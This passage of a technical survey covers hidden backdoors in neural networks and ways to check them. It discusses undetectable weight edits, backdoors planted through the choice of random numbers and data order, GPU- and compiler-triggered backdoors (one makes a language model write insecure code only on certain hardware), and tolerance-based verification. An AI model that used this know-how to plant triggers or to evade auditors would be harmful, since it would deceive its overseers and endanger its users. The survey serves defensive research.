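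| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT-Small | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack worked best on ViT-Small, where it reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The other two networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points. ViT-Small's embeddings also overlapped less with the secret direction than the others' did, which probably explains part of the difference. On traffic signs, success varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

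Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. They measured each detector's advantage, the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of noise-only models it flagged. An advantage of 1 means perfect detection. Over the nine configurations, the advantage averaged 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 across all three.

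These numbers are close to what guessing would give. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16, because the measure counts gaps in either direction. FeatureRE's score is also uninformative because, in eight of the nine configurations, it flagged either every model or none. UNICORN did better in some configurations. On SVHN, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18s and four of the ten noise-only ones.

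Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. The defender retrained the fully connected layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images, which nearly eliminated the backdoor in two configurations and left it almost untouched in three. Clean accuracy recovered much faster. After one pass, the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. A defender who watched only clean accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model was repaired.

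### The tested models and the proof

The proof is asymptotic, showing that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast. It therefore doesn't give the size of that advantage for a layer of 512 inputs. Cryptographers usually want an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't meet this standard, because some known algorithms solve Sparse PCA much faster than exhaustive search.

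At the tested sizes, measuring accuracy would expose many of the backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, the noise-only ResNet-18 scored 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored one scored 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If these scores are normally distributed, a defender who rejected every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and reject almost none of the others. This test would have an advantage of roughly 0.94, take seconds, and use only data the defender is assumed to have. It wouldn't work on ViT-Small, which lost just 0.2 points.

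The backdoor signal was also far stronger than the proof allows. The proof requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is now the number of edited columns. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so this expression is about 17. The published ratios put θ at 9,200 or more, over 500 times as large. Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ/k didn't rise systematically with d, which is compatible with a condition about ever wider layers. But if θ/k stayed at 419, its lowest ResNet-18 value, with ten edited columns, the expression would not reach θ until d had more than 760,000 digits. The condition doesn't set an exact cutoff for a given size, but these models are far outside the range it describes.

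When θ is 9,200, the noise no longer hides the signal from someone who has the original weights. The noise in one ResNet-18 column has a typical length of 22.6τ, while the multiple of s has a typical length of at least 96τ. After subtracting the original weights, a defender could find the secret direction with ordinary PCA.

Two refinements in the experiments further weaken the link with the proof. First, to get a stronger signal, Choudhary and colleagues derived the secret direction from the trigger optimization instead of drawing it at random. This direction is sparse only after a change of coordinates. Any direction is sparse in some set of coordinates, so the protection has to come from the defender's inability to guess the direction. They argue that different starting points lead the optimization to different directions, which is plausible, but the Sparse PCA assumption doesn't cover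 it. Second, they sorted the random multiples so that the target's closest competitors received the most negative ones. The exact match in the proof requires the columns to be independent draws, and after sorting they no longer are.

Choudhary and colleagues treat the proof as a substitute for testing against detectors designed to catch their attack, because it covers every efficient detector. But these models are far outside the proof's range, so such tests would have been worth running.

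The construction also requires a classifier that ends in fully connected layers. A network without them, such as one that labels every pixel of an image, would need a different proof. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left open whether suitable triggers exist for language models.

### Detecting a backdoor versus checking a reproduction

The usual definition of an undetectable backdoor compares the backdoored model with an honestly trained one. Choi and Wu's MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models* (2026), and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) both make this comparison. Choudhary and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with an honestly trained one that has Gaussian noise added to its weights, because nobody can describe the distribution of trained weights mathematically.

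Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this is a strong assumption, since ordinary training doesn't produce such noise-added models. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that it doesn't matter where the harmless model comes from, because a sound detector has to accept any model that contains no backdoor.

That answer is right for someone who asks whether a model contains a backdoor. But a verifier who repeats a training run asks whether that run produced this model, and may reject a harmless model because its weights are too far from the recomputed ones. Suppose the Gaussian noise is larger than the tolerance:

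| Released model | Contains a backdoor? | Correct result of the reproduction check |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the declared run | No | Accept |
| The same model with Gaussian noise | No | Reject |
| The same model with Gaussian noise and a backdoor | Yes | Reject |

This verifier always rejects both noisy models, so it can't tell them apart, which is consistent with the proof. But it also never accepts the backdoored model, so the impossibility result doesn't settle whether reproduction checks can stop the attack.

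If the tolerance is wide enough to accept the noise-only model, however, it will usually accept the backdoored one too. In the range where the proof holds, this is true of any efficient check that accepts nearly all noise-only models, so adding a test for the largest single difference or measuring each layer separately would not help. The attacker then has to keep the noise within the tolerance.

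Run-to-run noise can't simply replace the Gaussian noise. The proof needs noise that is independent for each weight and equally strong in every direction, and no one has shown that the differences between honest runs are like this. A trainer who wants the guarantee would have to add Gaussian noise on top of the run-to-run noise, which leaves less of the tolerance for the backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, instead of adding noise. On CIFAR-10, their trigger made an unedited ResNet-18 classify 33% of ships as trucks. After the edit, this rose to 93%, while accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 94% to 91%. They only conjecture that the edit is undetectable, and say that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights. They also assume that the defender has no clean reference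 model and can't train one, which excludes a verifier who repeats the training.

### How large the noise is

The edit can't be compared directly with noise from honest training, because Choudhary and colleagues don't publish the value of τ, only that they scaled it to the spread of the original weights in each column. But the published ratios show that the whole edit takes up much more of the tolerance than the added noise alone. With θ at 9,200 and 512 weights in a column, noise and signal together are about 4.4 times as long as the noise alone.

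Suppose τ were 1% of the size of a typical weight in ResNet-18's last layer. The noise would change that layer by 1%, and the whole edit would change it by 4.4%. On CIFAR-10, the layer holds 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. If those weights are of average size, the relative L2 change for the whole network is only about 0.09%. That is below the one-step replay error of 0.13% calculated earlier for ResNet-20 from *Proof-of-Learning*, although the networks differ. If τ were 10% of a typical weight, the change would be about 0.9%, well above that error. A verifier who applied the 0.13% limit to each layer separately would reject the edit in both cases.

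The effects on predictions are easier to compare. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian noise alone changed 0.47% of ResNet-18's predictions. This is small compared with the variation between honestly trained models. Summers and Dinneen found that honestly trained ResNet-18s disagreed on 4.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, about ten times as many, when every source of randomness varied. The complete edit had a larger effect than that. The backdoored model's accuracy was 8.5 points lower than the original's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8.5% of pictures.

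A trainer could instead declare the Gaussian noise as part of the recipe. The verifier would ask for the seed, generate the same noise and subtract it, leaving only the multiples of s and any run-to-run noise. Choudhary and colleagues use much the same method to measure the secret direction in their own models. They subtract the noise-only weights from the backdoored ones and recover the direction with a standard matrix calculation. Declared noise would therefore not hide the backdoor unless the trainer could choose the random numbers to suit it.

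## Backdoors planted through the choice of random numbers

Choudhary and colleagues' attack edits a finished model, so the edited weights differ from those a verifier gets by recomputing them. A trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor without editing anything. Honest training also needs random numbers, usually to set the starting weights and the order of the data. A dishonest trainer can choose these numbers based on a secret, then run the declared code on the declared data. Anyone who repeats the run with the same numbers gets the same backdoored model.

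### Random features that all flip together

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

They call a backdoor computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time detector has only a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from honest ones, meaning an advantage that shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size. In the white-box version of the definition, the detector sees all the weights and the training data. Choudhary and colleagues' attack can't meet this standard, but Goldwasser and colleagues meet it for a simple type of network called random Fourier features:

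h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

Each gᵢ is a random Gaussian vector and each bᵢ a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

The dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, which reverses its sign. Suppose s = (1, 1), g = (0.7, 1.8) and b = 0.04. For the input (1, 0.2), g·x + b is 1.1, and the cosine is 0.81. Adding s gives (2, 1.2), the sum becomes 3.6, and the cosine is −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the total does too, and the model reverses its decision. This can fail when the original total is close to zero, because the products gᵢ·s are only approximately half-integers.

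The vectors gᵢ lie in thin parallel slices perpendicular to s, which is why researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To someone who doesn't know the direction of s, they look like ordinary Gaussian samples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to tell this distribution from an ordinary Gaussian would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Revealing the random numbers doesn't help the detector, because they are already in the model's weights.

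They also describe a version, based on the Sparse PCA problem, for networks with another common type of hidden unit. Its guarantee is weaker because, as Eggen and colleagues note, a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible.

The main construction needs no special cryptographic software. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using 64 inputs, 1,200 random features and a key that changes 10 inputs. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean data was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for an honest model, and adding the key reversed 86.9% of predictions. When they drew the products closer to half-integers, the key reversed 99.9% of predictions, while a random false key reversed about the 50% expected by chance.

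None of the six statistical tests that Collins and colleagues ran distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because the tests checked general properties, such as whether the weights follow a bell curve, and none checked for the slices. The researchers also don't claim that the underlying lattice problem is hard at these sizes.

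The attack has two practical weaknesses. Using the key can reveal it, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can apply the difference to any other input. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful changes to the input than the key provides, so the key gives its owner little advantage. Neither weakness invalidates the proof of undetectability.

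### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that only the trainer can use. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making similar inputs produce different outputs. Choi and Wu describe a simple version for random Fourier features. If every gᵢ·s is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, adding s to the input leaves all the cosines almost unchanged.

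Bogdanov and colleagues' version works for deep networks of the form M(x) = f(Ax). The first layer, A, is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that training never changes. It compresses n inputs into m outputs, and f stands for all the later layers.

The trainer picks a secret vector z by tossing a coin for each of its n entries, which are all 1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of A from a Gaussian distribution, on the condition that its product with z is almost zero. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, 1), the row (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 1.0) qualifies, because 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 0. An unrestricted row of four Gaussian numbers would typically give a product of about 2 in size. Since Az is almost zero,

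A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. An attacker could use this to make a matching system accept an altered input as the original. The trainer could also use z for a legitimate purpose, to prove who trained the model.

The products can be as small as about √n × 2^(−n/m), so stronger compression makes the backdoor exponentially more powerful. If standard assumptions about lattice problems hold, no efficient algorithm without z can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

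### Why unlimited computation doesn't help

This backdoor also has a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't depend on the detector's computing power. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it is 0.1. A detector flagging a model is also an event, so no detector can have an advantage greater than the total variation distance, however long it runs.

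Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most on the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a first layer that compresses n = 1,000,000 numbers into m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. The bound covers the whole network because the trainer handles everything after the first layer honestly.

A detector with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ possible secrets and find z, but it would usually find similar vectors for an honest matrix too, so finding z would not prove that the matrix has a backdoor. The only statistical trace is that the trainer's method favors matrices with more such vectors. If one matrix has 105 and another has 95, the method favors the first by about 11% compared with honest sampling. The proof shows that the number of such vectors varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n.

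The bound is nearly tight, because a simple test comes close to it. Forcing a row's product with z to be almost zero removes nearly all of the row's component along z, which is one of n directions. This lowers the expected sum of the matrix's squared entries from mn to about mn − m, while the sum has a standard deviation of about √(2mn). With 784 inputs and 256 outputs, the expected sum falls by about 256 and the standard deviation is about 634. A threshold halfway between the two averages would flag about 58% of backdoored matrices and 42% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.16. The test is weak evidence against a single model, but an auditor with 100 models from the same trainer could add up the sums and see a shift of about four standard deviations.

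### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

The proof applies only to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a compressing Gaussian matrix that training leaves alone.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither merge different points nor push similar ones far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

These conditions exclude most ordinary networks, which train their first layer. They also exclude the final step of a typical classifier, which merges different points by reducing many numbers to a few class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce embeddings of pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale images of clothing. The network's frozen first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was about 89%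 accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In the example they show, adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot moved its embedding much less than switching to a picture of another ankle boot did.

This shows that the backdoor works, but not that it is undetectable at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't estimate the total variation distance for this network. Since √(256/784) is about 0.57, the theorem guarantees little here, even if we ignore its constants and logarithmic factors.

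Bogdanov and colleagues also tested much stronger secrets in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. Multiplying the weight matrix A by the secret vector z gave a vector of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors that three search algorithms found gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. The backdoor's owner therefore had a huge advantage over the algorithms. But the statistical guarantee doesn't cover secrets this strong, because honestly generated matrices would almost never have one. They suggest that efficient detectors might still fail, but they haven't proved it.

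### Backdoors from the choice and order of clean data

Networks with a trained first layer also depend on random numbers, because training normally picks the examples for each batch at random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues planted backdoors by controlling this choice, without changing any image or label (*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, 2021).

A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and very different batches can have similar averages. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, then looks for ordinary images whose average gradient is close to it. Training on those images moves the weights in nearly the same direction, although none of them contains the trigger.

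They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, after ten normal passes through CIFAR-10. With batches of 32 and a trigger that covered the whole picture, the attack success rate averaged 91.0%, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for normal training. Ordinary poisoning, which adds the trigger directly to the training data, reached a 99.7% success rate in their tests. A less conspicuous trigger made of nine white lines succeeded only 34% of the time, and success rates were also lower when the attacker had to estimate the gradients with a different network.

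The paper describes the backdoor attack as changing the order of the data, but it also changes how often each image appears, so some images can repeat and others can be left out. A verifier who checks that every image appears exactly once per pass could notice this. The attacks that only rearranged the data reduced accuracy or slowed training, and Shumailov and colleagues did not show that rearranging alone could plant a backdoor.

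### Why an exact replay would approve the model

Suppose a trainer uses one of these attacks and gives the verifier the data, the code, the starting weights and a list of the batches. The verifier repeats the run on identical hardware and gets exactly the same weights, so the backdoored model passes even the strictest tolerance check. Methods that remove rounding differences, such as those of Srivastava and colleagues, would only make the match more reliable.

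If the verifier retrained with different random numbers, it would get a model without the planted backdoor, but seed variation would make comparing that model with the trainer's useless. Testing whether the trainer's numbers look random wouldn't help either, because the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues are designed to pass every such test, within the limits of the papers' proofs.

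Whether a trainer can plant such a backdoor depends heavily on whether they supply the random numbers themselves or only a seed for a standard generator. Suppose each product in the network that Collins and colleagues built has to be within 0.001 of a half-integer. For a key chosen in advance, an honestly drawn row has about a 1 in 500 chance of qualifying, and all 1,200 rows have to qualify, so no feasible search through seeds would find such a matrix.

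A seed gives less protection against attacks on the data order. Shumailov and colleagues chose each malicious batch from 300 random candidates and found that three to five batches were enough for most models. If a seed set only the order of the final pass, getting three equally good batches by luck would take about 27 million seeds (300³), and getting five would take about 2.4 trillion. These figures are rough, but the smaller one is low enough that the trainer shouldn't be free to choose the seed.

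### Drawing the random numbers after the trainer commits

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

In a simple joint draw, each participant picks a number, combines it with random padding, and publishes a hash of the two. The padding stops others from guessing the number from the hash. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers and adds them up, keeping only the last digits. If two participants choose 7 and 5 and keep one digit, the result is 2. The hashes prevent anyone from changing their number after seeing the others, so one honest participant is enough to make the total unpredictable. A fixed public generator then expands the result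 into starting weights, batch orders and any other random numbers the recipe needs, including declared noise added after training.

The trainer has to commit to the code and data before the draw, for example by publishing their hashes. Otherwise, the trainer could adapt the code and data to the result. A trainer who knows how the generator will shuffle a file can rearrange the file beforehand so that the batches come out in any order the trainer wants. The commitment therefore has to cover the order of the examples in the file, the generator, and every setting that affects how the code uses random numbers.

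After such a draw, a trainer who wants to use Bogdanov and colleagues' attack has to find a secret vector for a matrix that already exists. Everyone else would have to solve the same problem to use the backdoor, so the assumption that it is too hard for them also protects the verifier from the trainer.

The trainer could still abandon a run with an unhelpful draw and ask for another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this "grinding", and its security assumptions include a limit on retries that auditors can check. The same rule would suit training. A trainer with 1,000 secret retries can wait for a one-in-a-thousand result, but auditors would notice if the trainer had to publish and explain every restart. In a joint draw, the last participant to reveal a number can see the result first and refuse to continue, so refusals need to count as restarts.

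Drawing the random numbers publicly doesn't make the committed data or code safe. Doctored examples or malicious code can plant a backdoor with almost any seed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their remedies suit a client who specifies the whole training procedure and needs only computing power from the trainer. If the client also relies on the trainer to choose the data and design the model, the trainer has many other ways to plant a backdoor. A public draw also can't repair a model already trained with random numbers the trainer chose.

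It also does not remove run-to-run noise, so the verifier still needs a tolerance, and the trainer can still try to hide an edit within that tolerance.

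## Weight edits triggered by differences between processors

Möller and colleagues used rounding differences between processors, which a verifier usually just has to allow for, as a trigger. They edited image classifiers so that a chosen photograph gets its correct label on one type of GPU and a wrong label on another. The photograph contains no special pattern, and both GPUs load the same weights.

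In the matrix calculation described earlier, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. If a program returned "yes" for any result above 0.9999995, it would return "yes" on the A100 and "no" on the H100. A classifier makes a similar comparison when it picks the class with the highest score, so a tiny difference can change the label if two classes are almost tied.

Near-ties also occur without an attack. Shanmugavelu (2025) and five co-authors found that changing only the order of additions can make a classifier mislabel an input close to a decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. The attack deliberately creates a near-tie for an input the attacker has chosen.

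### From a clear answer to a near-tie

The attacker can't simply train the model to give different outputs on different processors, because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and rounding errors change abruptly. Möller and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages.

The first stage is ordinary training on one processor. The loss combines the gap between the two highest scores for the target image, a penalty if the original class no longer comes first, and the squared L2 distance from the original weights. Suppose the model scores a photograph 9 for "ambulance" and 6 for "minibus". After this stage, the scores might be 7.000001 and 7.000000, so the model still classifies the photograph as "ambulance".

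In the second stage, the attacker makes small modifications to the model and tests them on both processors until the labels differ. One kind of modification reorders units inside the model, together with their connections to the next layer. This changes the rounding errors, although it would change nothing in exact arithmetic, where 2 + 3 + 4 equals 4 + 2 + 3. The other kind flips five bits in the weights, which slightly changes the calculation itself. If no modification makes the labels differ, the attacker returns to the first stage.

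On a vision transformer (ViT), the first stage alone, which creates the near-tie, made the processors disagree in 56% of attempts. Adding reordering raised this to 90%, adding bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

### Success on five GPU set-ups

Möller and colleagues attacked three classifiers trained on ImageNet: ViT, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S. They used four Nvidia GPU models and treated the A100 as two set-ups, with and without a feature that divides one physical GPU into several virtual ones. For every pair of set-ups, they made 100 attempts in each of three number formats (one 32-bit and two 16-bit), each attempt with a new random target image. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts after which the two processors gave the target image different labels.

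In a harder test, only one GPU was supposed to mislabel the image, while all the others labelled it correctly. The table gives the 32-bit results for pairs, averaged over the four pairs that include each GPU, and then the results of the harder test.

| GPU | ViT, pairs | ResNet, pairs | EfficientNet, pairs | ViT, this GPU only | ResNet, this GPU only | EfficientNet, this GPU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
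| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100, divided | 98% | 75% | 100% | 93% | – | 94% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |

Both 75% averages result from one pair of processors. The normal and divided A100s compute ResNet identically, bit for bit, so that pair scored zero, while the other three scored 100%. Möller and colleagues report success above 94% for all other pairs. This is slightly overstated, because the ViT averages of 94% have a standard deviation of 6 points, so some pairs must have scored lower. In the 16-bit formats, the averages were at least 99.75%, excluding the identical pair.

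The edited models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would show almost no change. However, each backdoor affects only the chosen image. When the attacker tried to make several unrelated images trigger a disagreement in the same model, the success rate fell with each added image. It stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with more.

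To find out where the disagreement arises, Möller and colleagues ran the first layers on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another GPU and finished the calculation there. In ResNet and EfficientNet, small differences accumulated over many layers. In ViT, the first layer often contributed most, but the attack worked just as well on pairs of GPUs that computed that layer identically. Making one type of operation consistent would therefore not be enough to prevent the attack.

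### Noise, batching, precision and fine-tuning

Möller and colleagues tested four defences, including adding random noise to the input. Noise had little effect on the attack up to about 1,000 times the smallest step between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but the attack's success fell quickly beyond that. In 32-bit arithmetic, this is a change of about 0.01%, so noise too small to see might be enough. The group had already proposed a similar defence in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (2025), where the attacker alters the input instead of the weights to make different software libraries disagree. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, describes that defence as a tiny amount of noise derived from a secret key.

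Processing several images together changes the order of the calculations, but it did not reliably stop the attack. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the attack's success rate stayed near 100%, dropped to about 50% or 20%, or fell almost to zero. When the 32-bit models ran partly in 16-bit arithmetic, the attack succeeded about 25% of the time on ViT, 20% on EfficientNet and 10% on ResNet.

Fine-tuning on clean images was the most effective defence. A single training step reduced the attack's success rate to 5.98% for ViT, 0.34% for ResNet and zero for EfficientNet. After three steps, the rate was at most 0.62% for every model. But these rates count only disagreements between the two GPUs, so a defence is counted as successful even if it makes both GPUs give the target image the same wrong label.

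### Neurons that detect the arithmetic

An attacker can also build a network that detects how a computer does its arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, 2025) describes detector neurons, whose output depends on the precision or order of the calculations.

One example is a unit that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1, because they cancel. In 64-bit arithmetic, the total is 1 in either order. Later layers can use this 0 or 1 as a switch between two behaviours.

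Formal verifiers are programs that try to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input within some range. Szász points out that they examine only the theoretical model of the network, so a proof may not hold on the computer that runs the network.

Building the unit in this example directly would require weights of almost 17 million, which would stand out among ordinary ones. Möller and colleagues' attack avoids such conspicuous weights because it penalizes distance from the original weights and relies on rounding errors already present in the model. The tradeoff is that it works only on a few chosen images.

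### Language models that respond to the processor

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to chosen inputs. They fine-tuned a language model in two stages and merged the changes into its ordinary weights. The first stage amplifies rounding differences inside the model until a weighted sum of its internal values reveals which processor the model is running on. The second makes the model's output depend on that signal.

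In the main demonstration, the attacker wanted a model with 8 billion weights to write insecure code on an A100 but not on the H200 that an auditor might use. The model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of test scenarios on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200, compared with 11.8% before the second stage. Its scores on two standard tests of general ability changed by less than 2 percentage points. An auditor with only an H200 would find the model slightly worse than before at writing secure code.

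The trigger can also be a difference in software on the same machine. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that need both a trigger word and the speed optimizations that companies switch on when they deploy a model. Across seven language models and four tasks, triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average after a standard compiler optimized the model. Without optimization, the models gave the harmless answer to about 89% of triggered inputs.

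Higher precision shrinks the differences, but it did not remove the backdoor when Wang and colleagues tried it. Harmless answers in the unoptimized models fell to 23.0%, while the attacker's answers in the optimized ones stayed at 77.1%. These figures add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the two versions now agreed and usually gave the attacker's answer. The backdoor had become an ordinary one that needed only the trigger word, which makes it easier to find.

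Loose and colleagues report that using 32-bit arithmetic, or deleting the smallest 10% of weights, stopped their attack with almost no loss of ability. But they tested these defences on a model that adds an invisible marker to its answers, with a different marker for each processor, and counted only prompts where both markers were correct. This score would also fall to zero if the model produced the same marker on every processor. A score of zero therefore shows that the model's output no longer distinguishes the processors, but not that an insecure-code backdoor would disappear. Möller and colleagues built working backdoors directly in 32-bit arithmetic, so higher precision does not protect against an attacker who expects it.

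Fine-tuning on clean data has stronger support. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the attacker's answers to at most 2% for every model, while at least 98% of the unoptimized models' answers were harmless.

### Testing on several kinds of processor

A behavioural test on one type of processor can miss what the model does on another, so testers can run the same tests on every type that will serve users and compare the results. This should work well against Loose and colleagues' attack, which needs no special input. By their figures, 40 coding tasks on each processor would produce about 20 vulnerable programs on the A100 and 6 on the H200.

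It works much less well when the attack also needs a particular input. Random test images would almost never include the one that Möller and colleagues' attacker chose, and ordinary prompts wouldn't contain Wang and colleagues' trigger word. Someone who investigates a reported error may have the right image, but will see the correct label if they rerun it on a development machine with a different GPU, so they need to use the type of processor that made the mistake. Even then, a disagreement on one image doesn't prove tampering, because untampered models also have near-ties between labels.

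Testing one GPU from each family may not be enough either. The attack could make the divided A100 and the normal one disagree on ViT and EfficientNet, even though both had the same chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two versions of the H100 and an H200 produced identical internal values for one language model. But Loose and colleagues, using a different model and number format, could tell an H100 from an H200 by the invisible marker 92% of the time. The safest test therefore uses the same hardware, software, number format and batch size as the real service.

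A comparison between GPUs has to keep everything else the same, including the prompt. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a model whose prompt template automatically inserted the date. When tests ran past midnight, the changed date alone made answers on different GPUs diverge by up to 37.6%.

Developers could also remove the differences that act as the trigger. The same paper presents routines that fix the order of additions in a language model's linear layers, which do most of the computation. In all seven test cases, the routines produced bit-for-bit identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100, while an earlier method that relied on higher precision never produced identical results on all three. The routines don't cover attention and some other operations, where small differences could remain. If a service removed every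 difference, the model would behave the same way on all the service's processors, so test results from one would apply to the others.

### What a reproduction check might find

Comparing weights avoids having to choose a processor, because the weight file is the same on all of them. But Möller and colleagues didn't test whether their edited models would pass a reproduction check, or report how much their edits changed the weights.

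Some of their edits reorder a layer's units, which moves its weights to new positions. A thorough shuffle would put the layer about as far from the original as an independently trained one, even though it computes nearly the same function, so a verifier who compares the files weight by weight would reject it immediately. However, bit flips alone worked almost as well on ViT, and flipping a low-order bit changes a weight very little.

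The remaining change, made by gradient descent in the first stage, has to alter the scores for only one image, so it could be smaller than the changes Garg and colleagues needed for a trigger that works on any image. Without a published distance, nobody can compare this change with the noise of honest training.

One further step of fine-tuning removed at least 94% of these backdoors, so a trainer would probably have to make the edit after the last training step. A verifier with the final checkpoints could replay that step and would have to tolerate only replay error.

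## Attacks on a tolerance for rounding error in model outputs

A verifier who replays a training step has to accept any result within the replay error, so it matters how much harm an attacker could do within that margin. Most tests of this involve inference (running a finished model on an input). Some designers of verification schemes do not address the question. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), for example, treats any deviation within its error budget as rounding noise rather than an attack. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested their scheme against an attacker who knows the exact tolerance.

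TAO is a protocol for checking whether a remote host ran a known model correctly. A dishonest host might run a smaller model to save money, or alter the answer. Anyone with a comparable computer can repeat the calculation, but a different GPU will give slightly different numbers. TAO therefore has a tolerance for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication. The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations.

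### Two tolerances for each operation

The first tolerance is a worst-case bound based on IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of a basic calculation by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, and in the worst case all the rounding errors point the same way. The total error is then at most about

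(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Real rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, a bound with 4√(n − 1) in place of n − 1 holds with at least 99.93% probability. For 4,097 numbers of size 1, the strict bound is about 1 and the probabilistic bound is about 0.06.

Yao and colleagues based the second tolerance on measurements. They ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU, then compared every operation's output between each pair of GPUs. An output can contain millions of numbers, so they recorded how the differences were distributed, including the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum. The threshold at each percentile is the largest value they saw there, multiplied by three as a safety margin. These thresholds restrict both sparse and diffuse changes, because altering one number a lot exceeds the threshold for the maximum, and altering every number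 by the maximum allowed amount exceeds the threshold for the median.

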